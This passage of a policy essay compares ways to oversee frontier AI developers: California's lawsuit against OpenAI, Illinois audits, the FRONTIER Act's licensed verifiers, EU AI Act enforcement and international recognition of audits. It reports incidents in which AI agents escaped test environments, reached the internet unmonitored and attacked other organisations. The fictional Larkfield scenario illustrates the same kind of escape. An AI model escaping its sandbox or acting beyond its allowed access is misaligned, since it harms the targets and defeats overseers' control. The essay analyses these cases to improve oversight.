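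California's first claim against OpenAI is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which concerns conduct that affects a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by the OpenAI Foundation and 80 by OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, though it might count them differently.

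The orders Bonta wants could matter much more to OpenAI. He has asked the court to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct and, as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported, test and develop its models safely. The Illinois act gives no power to change how a company tests its models, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

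During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that there had been some 80 incidents, more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But the state got little detail, according to its complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI says it has cooperated. An attorney general who could read a full audit report, as S10373 would allow, would know which failures to ask about.

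### Late action, scarce expertise and federal power

Bonta sued about four months after the attack. Critics who say attorneys general act only after harm can fairly cite this case, but the criticism applies less to an audit law. Illinois can penalise a developer for a missing audit or a broken promise before anyone is hurt. It also requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and protects safety staff who take their concerns to the attorney general. But it does not require an audit before release, so a developer could release a dangerous model in February and not receive the auditor's criticism until the following winter.

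A shortage of technical staff may be harder to overcome. An attorney general has to judge whether an auditor was too lenient, whether a redaction hides a violation and what safer testing would involve. After deaths linked to ChatGPT in 2025, Bonta said his office was interested in the outcome and would leave OpenAI to work out how to make the product safer (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Focusing on outcomes makes sense for a chatbot that harms children, because parents and doctors can see the harm, but it works less well for a badly isolated test environment, which may look fine from outside until an agent escapes.

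An attorney general's office without engineers can get much of the expertise it lacks from a good auditor, but it will struggle to recognise a bad one. Illinois could use the developers' fees to hire specialists at its emergency management agency. These specialists could advise the attorney general, although the act gives the agency no power to inspect a developer.

Companies also object that they will face conflicting state rules. The requirements of SB 315 and S10373 mostly add to each other, and a developer could obey both. From 2029, however, an auditor acceptable in Illinois might lack accreditation in New York, and the developer would then have to hire a second one from a small pool of experts. Court orders could conflict more seriously. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, each in its own courts, according to Reuters. If several states also sued over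 testing, judges could order the same developer to make incompatible changes.

Congress could end these differences by overriding the state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, which Bonta opposed and which failed that July, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office. Illinois's procedure for accepting federal standards would help only if Congress required audits of similar quality. A federal law could instead replace the Illinois act with weaker checks or none. General consumer protection law might survive a ban on AI rules, depending on the ban's wording. Attorneys general could then still sue as Bonta has done, but without a yearly audit report to guide their investigations.

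## Private verifiers licensed by government

A government can create a specialist office to catch the poor audits that an attorney general might miss. The office would license and supervise a few private verifiers to audit frontier developers, and would bar any verifier whose work turns out badly. Supporters expect private organisations to invent better tests than a ministry would, and to change them without waiting for a new law.

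### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out the theory behind this arrangement, which they first proposed in 2019. They argue that existing AI governance tends to fail in one of two ways. Legislators and regulators struggle to translate an aim such as safety into technical requirements for systems that even their designers find hard to predict. Governments therefore often leave the details to industry standards bodies. These bodies settle questions of value, such as how much risk people should bear for the sake of efficiency, without answering to voters.

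Under this proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank lets through, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Each company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete on methods. One might, for example, write software that continually samples a bank's transactions. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set and can revoke the licence of any that fail.

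Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, also endorsed a market in AI testing companies in 2024. Support from people from the regulated companies is a reason to look closely at how the government would supervise the private regulators, though it does not make the idea wrong.

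Supervision by outcomes works best where harm is common enough to count. Suppose one regulator's banks let through fraud in 2 per cent of transactions and a stricter regulator's banks in 1 per cent. Over a million transactions each, the government would find 20,000 frauds in one group and 10,000 in the other, and could act within months. Now suppose a lenient AI verifier leaves its client with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict one leaves a 1 per cent chance. The chance of a clean record after five years is about 90 per cent (0.98⁵) for the lenient verifier and about 95 per cent (0.99⁵) for the strict one. These figures are invented, but with any risk this rare, officials could wait many years and still not know which verifier was better.

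For catastrophic risks, a licensing office has to judge the verifiers' methods in advance, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments are assumed to lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets do not suit every problem. Their examples from banking and road safety are easier cases than frontier AI.

### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have turned much of this theory into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its 22 July text, would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license and oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs). The bill defines a frontier model by the same computing threshold as Illinois and would subject the larger developers of such models to two separate checks.

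| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Very large: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months |
| Who does it | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Under Secretary |
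| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and precautions adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

Very large developers have both duties. The spending test brings in well-funded laboratories that have few customers. A company that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI would need an audit under this bill, whereas Illinois would exempt it for its low revenue. But because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, one that spent $50 billion and earned only $4 billion would not need the IVO assessment, although its models might be the most dangerous. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan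 FRONTIER Act*, defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the duties to a company that had learned to build equally dangerous models cheaply.

The compliance audit provisions closely follow the Illinois law, often word for word. The developer must give the auditor somewhat broader access, to staff and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, leaving developers less room to set themselves an easy standard.

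An IVO has the harder job because it must decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The assessment covers both the models the company releases and those it uses only internally. The bill uses the same high threshold as Illinois for what counts as a catastrophe.

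Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the flexibility of this approach. He points out in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill does not fix detailed technical standards in law, so that practice can change as models do. An IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and explain how it would keep them up to date.

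But to apply this flexible test, an IVO must weigh how much good a model will do against a small chance of mass death, and the bill provides no method for doing so. An optimistic verifier who expects a model to cure several diseases could accept a great deal of risk, while a more sceptical one would reject the same model with the same safeguards. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of value judgement. The Under Secretary could settle the matter by rule, or by refusing to license verifiers whose plans give benefits too much weight, but the bill does not require the office to specify how much risk a given benefit justifies.

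The assessments also have no fixed start date. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. A very large developer would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the office first licensing one with room for a client, but there is no deadline for that first licence. If good applicants were slow to appear, the developers would have only their annual compliance audits, which start a year after enactment regardless.

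### One finding, from report to emergency order

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer, has become very large. Its framework requires it to monitor every agent with access to the company's code, and its staff now always do. A compliance auditor would have nothing to report. But the IVO notices that agents in hacking tests can reach the internet unmonitored, because the framework does not cover tests. It recommends that Larkfield monitor these agents, and disconnect them from the internet until it can.

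On 1 March the IVO sends this finding to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time. Larkfield has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it will do. On 15 March it promises to start monitoring in June, but refuses to disconnect the agents because that would delay a release. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on the plan, and on 22 March it calls the plan inadequate. By 31 March Larkfield must send the Under Secretary this opinion with a summary of the findings, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The bill does not require anyone to publish the opinion, so the public could learn about the weakness without learning that Larkfield's remedy was too slow.

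The IVO's next regular report might not come until September, but the Under Secretary can order an ad hoc assessment before then whenever the office needs to check an earlier finding, see whether a developer has made a correction, or follow a change in risk.

On 10 May the IVO learns that Larkfield's newest model can break out of the test environment. It concludes that its March recommendations are no longer enough, so it must send a supplemental report within seven days. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the report arrives on 17 May, Larkfield replies to the IVO on 24 May, and the IVO gives its opinion on 31 May. The Under Secretary receives Larkfield's response and the opinion by 7 June, four weeks after the discovery.

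The process is faster in an emergency. If the IVO also decides on 10 May that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 13 May. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must first give Larkfield notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait.

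If the Secretary serves the order on 15 May, it takes effect at once. Larkfield has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses by 29 June at the latest, 45 days after service. Before then the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary finds that the danger persists. Larkfield can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but until a final order exists, it can challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Breaking either order can cost $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who does so wilfully faces up to ten years in prison.

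These powers are severe, but nothing comparable was available in March, when Larkfield refused to disconnect its agents. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day a developer fails to hire an IVO, withholds access, misses a deadline or gives the Under Secretary false information in its response. The US attorney general can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports, although a federal suit over the same violations suspends the state's. These penalties don't cover refusing to make a recommended correction, so Larkfield could not be fined for leaving its agents online until June, provided it told the truth about its plans.

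Fathom, the non-profit that has promoted California's certification scheme and the IVO model, noticed this gap as soon as the sponsors introduced the bill. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill warmly but called for tools to make companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). With that power, the Under Secretary could have had Larkfield's agents disconnected in April.

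### State laws and federal pre-emption

California regulates auditors, through AB 1405's register and SB 813's working groups on standards, but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors but does not regulate the auditors. Virginia legislators have also considered independent verification organizations (IVOs), in HB 797. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act would both license verifiers and require companies to use them.

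The bill would also displace much of what the states have done. The July text forbids states to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reporting. Illinois could probably no longer enforce its audit requirement, and New York could not add the verifiers proposed in S10373. The word "new" leaves some doubt, since a state could argue that it does not cover obligations already in force. California's two laws on auditors are more likely to survive because the ban covers only obligations on developers. An auditor on California's register would still need a federal licence to act as an IVO under the bill.

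The bill would let states keep their general laws, rules for businesses that merely use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases. It would therefore leave the legal basis of California's suit against OpenAI in place.

The ban on state rules would cover more companies than the federal duties that would replace them. It protects any company that builds an AI model, including one too small to need a federal audit. The ban would also take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, so a state's disclosure duty could end months before the federal one began.

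Obernolte and Trahan had tried a longer draft in June, called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, still objected at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill covers fewer subjects than the draft, but its ban on state rules has no expiry date, which gives him more cause for concern.

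Trahan's November revisions would turn the ban into a floor, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would be preempted (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This would preserve a strict state audit law, but someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. If Illinois required a yearly audit of more subjects and Congress required an assessment of fewer subjects every six months, the Illinois law would be stricter in scope and the federal law in frequency.

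Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told the December panel that what matters is having a single harmonised national approach. Companies might not get one if federal law set only a minimum standard, because a verifier could need a federal licence and, if New York passed its bill, accreditation there as well. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Few states would then have a reason to go further, so the rules would be mostly uniform, as Schruers wants.

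The bill has made little progress. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan had still not released the full text of her revisions by the end of November.

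Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must start again, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ted Lieu, one of the party's new House leaders, would reject a federal law that stopped states from going further, and he is drafting his own bill on testing and audits (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The licensing scheme may well return in 2027, but probably without the July version of pre-emption.

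### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

Competition could make verifiers better at finding danger, but it could also encourage them to please developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer chooses its IVO and may prefer one that asks few questions and expects great benefits from every model. Very few companies would meet the threshold of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A verifier with two clients would lose perhaps half its income if one left, and the bill does not limit how often a developer may switch. The bill forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, but it does not extend this ban to IVOs. The Under Secretary would have to do so in the rules on conflicts of interest.

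Fathom relies on the threat of revocation to keep verifiers honest. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The office must later revoke the licence if the IVO departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

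That exception is the cleverest part of the design because it gives IVOs a reason to report flaws. An IVO that reports a flaw in its largest client's model may lose the client, but it cannot lose its licence over any later disaster. If it keeps quiet, it keeps the client but risks its whole business. Reporting is therefore the safer choice for an IVO that expects officials to discover such flaws.

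The weak point is that officials might not discover a lenient verifier. Catastrophes are rare, so it could operate for years before one exposed it. The bill does give the office better information than disasters alone would. Developers must report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody is harmed, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count. Repeated incidents among one verifier's clients would be a warning. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment to test the first verifier's findings, and could assign it to a different IVO.

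The client and the government also receive an IVO's final report at the same time, so the client cannot soften it before the government reads it. The IVO could still discuss its findings with the client beforehand, as auditors usually do to avoid mistakes. An IVO that wanted to be lenient would have little need to hide a finding. It could choose slightly easier tests or assume slightly larger benefits, and an outsider would find it hard to show that either choice was dishonest.

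The exception might also encourage IVOs to pad their reports. An IVO worried about its licence could recommend 60 corrections of all kinds so that at least one would cover whatever went wrong, and Larkfield's engineers would have to guess which ones mattered. The bill partly prevents this, because the IVO must have identified the relevant failure and recommended adequate action, but a long enough list could pass that test by luck.

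Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence when few organisations hold one. If one of only two IVOs lost its licence, its clients would have to move to the other at short notice, and the other might not have enough staff to take them on. The remaining IVO would also know that the government could hardly revoke its licence too. To warn of such problems, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their ability to meet demand and their independence. These reports could show Congress that the market had failed, but they would not increase the number of verifiers.

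Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers to be careful, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance would by definition not be liable. Victims could therefore recover nothing from a careless verifier, and could not recover property losses even from a dishonest one.

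There is a decent argument for giving verifiers some protection from liability, because a single catastrophe could cause many billions of dollars in damage, far more than a small research organisation could pay, and few would enter the market if one mistake could ruin them. Congress could address this by capping damages or by protecting only verifiers who took reasonable care, but the bill's immunity also covers negligence. The bill's daily fines apply only to developers. An IVO may not knowingly make false statements in its reports, but the main penalty for doing so is losing its licence, so holding IVOs accountable depends almost entirely on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

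These safeguards make it risky for a verifier to conceal a flaw it has found, but they do much less to prevent it from searching a little less thoroughly than it could. The main reason to expect that problem is that developers can choose and dismiss their verifiers. Congress could limit that freedom without giving up competition, for example by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs or by requiring a developer to explain why it changed verifiers.

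### How close the licensing office comes to an inspectorate

Private organisations would do the inspecting, so the Under Secretary would not run a central inspectorate, but the Commerce Department would hold most of the other powers. It would set minimum rules for frameworks, approve the methods of every IVO, receive every assessment and decide when a developer needed an extra one. It could read the unredacted reports and the evidence behind them, and would receive summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that large developers use internally. The Secretary could halt the development or use of a frontier model, including one from a developer too small to need an IVO.

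The bill gives the Secretary an unusual amount of power. The Secretary's emergency orders would be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who is expected to understand the technology, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill would therefore still create a single powerful authority, though some people prefer private verifiers because they distrust such an authority.

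The department would have no inspectors with a right to enter a developer's offices and test its models. If Larkfield's IVO overlooked the unmonitored agents, the Under Secretary could order another IVO to look, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem. This dependence on private verifiers would be most serious in an emergency. Within a few weeks, the Secretary would have to defend an order at a hearing and show that adequate evidence supported it. The company opposing the order would have engineers who know the model far better. The IVO's report would help, unless the IVO had missed the danger or disagreed with the order.

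A competent licensing office would need its own technical experts, if only to choose good verifiers and argue with developers. Trahan's revisions would increase that need by creating an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and letting officials order corrections. Once such an office existed, giving its experts the right to inspect developers would be a fairly small legal step, though it would require many more staff. Until then, most of what the government knew about a developer would come from that developer and the verifier it had chosen. A verifier that found an imminent danger could only refer it to the Secretary, and the bill would not require the Secretary to act.

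## Regional market rules and recognition of foreign audits

Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. They cannot easily make a foreign developer hire a verifier or open its files, but they can decide what it may sell to their citizens. Some supporters of third-party audits therefore propose that each jurisdiction require an audit for access to its market, and accept audits done elsewhere if they are good enough. A developer could then use one audit to meet the requirements of the EU, Japan and Brazil.

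The European Union has gone furthest in regulating models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that tested models lacked the power to act on its findings.

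### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

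The EU does not require anyone to approve a frontier model before it goes on sale, whereas a notified body has to check lifts and many medical devices first. The AI Office supervises frontier developers directly and intervenes when it sees a reason to.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, sells its models in Europe, and the AI Office wants to know how it isolates agents during hacking tests. The Office starts by requesting documents under Article 91 of the Act. If these are not enough to judge whether Larkfield complies, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. For this purpose, the Office does not have to show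 that the documents were insufficient.

On paper, the European Commission can demand far more access than OpenAI has given its voluntary assessors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that Larkfield's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with the model. The Commission can also make Larkfield switch off its logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

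The Commission may hire outside experts to do this work, either from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. Larkfield may object that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but it has no veto. In judging independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer over at least the past 12 months. Apollo Research, which is under contract to OpenAI, would therefore be a doubtful choice even for an evaluation of Anthropic, though the rule does not exclude it. The people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it under such contracts, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

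If the evaluators find a serious weakness, the Commission can require Larkfield to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access. If Larkfield had a turnover of €6 billion, its maximum fine would be €180 million, but Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation.

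Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If it has initial evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the European market before opening proceedings. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order, while the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days. But the European order would apply only to the European market, so Larkfield could go on training and using the model in California. The US Secretary of Commerce could stop both under the FRONTIER Act.

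Within the EU, the AI Office is close to a central inspectorate. The Commission interprets the rules, chooses the experts, can do the testing and imposes the fines, while national authorities deal with most other AI systems. The Office does not yet inspect every developer, and it may not have enough staff to. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that it gained 38 staff when enforcement began, and it also handles rules on deepfakes and chatbots. Worldwide, it is one of many regulators, and countries outside the EU do not have to accept its conclusions.

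### What the Code of Practice asks of outside evaluators

Developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, to show that they meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They also agree to give such evaluators free access, after a model's release, to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards.

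A developer can release a model without outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Competent evaluators are so scarce that a developer might use this exception in good faith.

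Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her description is somewhat stronger than the Act's text. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test their own models but does not specify who must do this. The requirement to use external experts comes from the voluntary code, and a company that has not signed it may try to prove compliance in another way.

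The code also calls only for an evaluation of the model, not an audit of the company. To learn whether a manager at Larkfield had approved a release too early, the AI Office would itself have to request the decision log or interview staff.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before its powers took effect, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

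Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for AI models began on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

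In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations, and it sent both companies more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still did not know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, which is a problem for any system that relies on developers to report. The Commission can learn from written questions only what a company already knows or is willing to look for, but an auditor with access to the monitoring records might find incidents that the company has missed.

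The replies arrived on 24 November, according to the French technology site KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that in early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but might delay them until January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information". Four months after enforcement began, it had fined nobody over the incidents.

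A court might overturn a fine. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and some experts think it therefore does not cover the escapes, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagrees, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. If the experts are right, a market rule would miss much of the danger from models that a company keeps for internal use, and the Hugging Face attack started with such models.

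The Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, etailment reports. Hungary wants to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access evaluators should have, when a company may redact their reports, and whether a body such as the AI Office should grade them. A public list of graded evaluators would also be useful outside Europe, because countries without their own experts could see whose work the EU trusts.

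### Accreditation and the limits of a certificate

Other industries already have a way to decide which foreign auditors to trust. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, using forestry as an example. The Forest Stewardship Council sets a standard for responsible logging. More than forty certifiers check forestry companies against it and issue certificates, and a separate accreditation body checks the certifiers. A furniture maker who has never heard of a particular certifier can rely on its certificate because the accreditation body has examined the certifier's work.

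A buyer in Japan may know nothing about the body that accredited a certifier in Brazil. Two international associations address this through arrangements in which accreditation bodies evaluate one another. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covers laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covers certifiers. Accreditation bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. These agreements bind the accreditation bodies but not governments, so a regulator still has to decide whether to accept a foreign certificate.

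ISO/IEC 42001, an AI standard from 2023, already fits this chain. It sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers who audit organisations against 42001, including what their auditors have to know about AI. A government that wanted to recognise foreign AI audits quickly could require a 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier.

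That would be a mistake for frontier models, because the certificate describes the company's management and not the model. The certifier checks whether the company has an AI policy, responsible staff, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and a way to correct faults. The company decides how much risk is acceptable and which parts of its business the certificate covers. Larkfield could obtain one for its customer chatbot and leave out the coding agents it uses internally. Even if it included them, the certifier could confirm that staff had followed the procedure for assessing the risk of an escape without finding out whether an agent could escape.

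Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one had a model capable of attacking a hospital. The certificate still has some value, since a company that routinely traces its faults is more likely to notice an unmonitored agent. But a regulator worried about catastrophe could not use it to tell whether a company's model has such dangerous capabilities.

Accrediting the laboratories that test models would tie recognition more closely to the dangers those models pose. But accreditation normally covers particular test methods, and there are no agreed methods yet for measuring whether a model deceives its developers or could help someone build a weapon. An accreditation body could confirm today that a laboratory keeps good records and protects a model's weights, but it would find it much harder to confirm that the laboratory's tests detect what they should.

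The EU's AI Act allows only limited acceptance of foreign auditors' results. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two conditions. The foreign body must meet the Act's requirements, and the EU must have a recognition agreement with its country. The recital also encourages the Commission to seek such agreements.

This recognition concerns conformity assessments, the checks that the Act requires for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessments, so there is no European approval for a foreign body to issue. If a licensed American verifier assessed Larkfield next year, its report would have no special legal status in the EU. Larkfield could submit the report as evidence and could ask the same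 organisation to do the outside evaluation under the code of practice, but the AI Office could disregard both.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that governments vouch for one another's regulators, rather than their auditors, through an International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify the states that meet them, rather than companies or models. Each state would supervise its own developers under its own laws and regulator, and the organization would check whether that supervision met the standards.

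Member states would enforce the rules through trade, by passing laws that bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states the specialised chips that AI requires. After a transition period, a state might have to adopt these restrictions to keep its own certificate. This last rule is clever because countries usually have to coordinate to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave the cost to the others. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and countries would have to coordinate to avoid it.

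Trager and colleagues take the approach from aviation, where a UN agency audits each state's oversight of its airlines and the United States can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. Ports can similarly detain ships from states that neglect maritime rules. Trager and colleagues see an advantage in keeping international inspectors away from AI developers. Governments with leading AI companies would worry that foreign inspectors might take secrets home, and they are more likely to join if only their own regulators see a model's weights.

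This design needs a central inspectorate less than it may seem to, but it still needs central institutions to agree on the standards, audit the regulators and decide when a state has failed. Every member's trade rules would depend on that last decision, and states would fight over who controls it. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes and permanent seats for powerful states, which might otherwise refuse to take part. The central organisation could also monitor companies directly for states that lack the capacity, acting as their inspectorate. Every other state would need a competent regulator of its own and would have to choose between private verifiers and public inspectors.

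The United States is the hardest case. Several of the most important developers are American, and no federal law yet requires them to have an audit. An honest international body might therefore have to refuse the country a certificate. Other members would then have to block a large part of the world's AI services, along with other goods made with them. American companies with excellent safety practices would lose those markets along with the careless ones. Recognising individual auditors avoids this problem, because a country could admit the models of a well-audited American company even if it considered American law inadequate.

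### One audit for many markets

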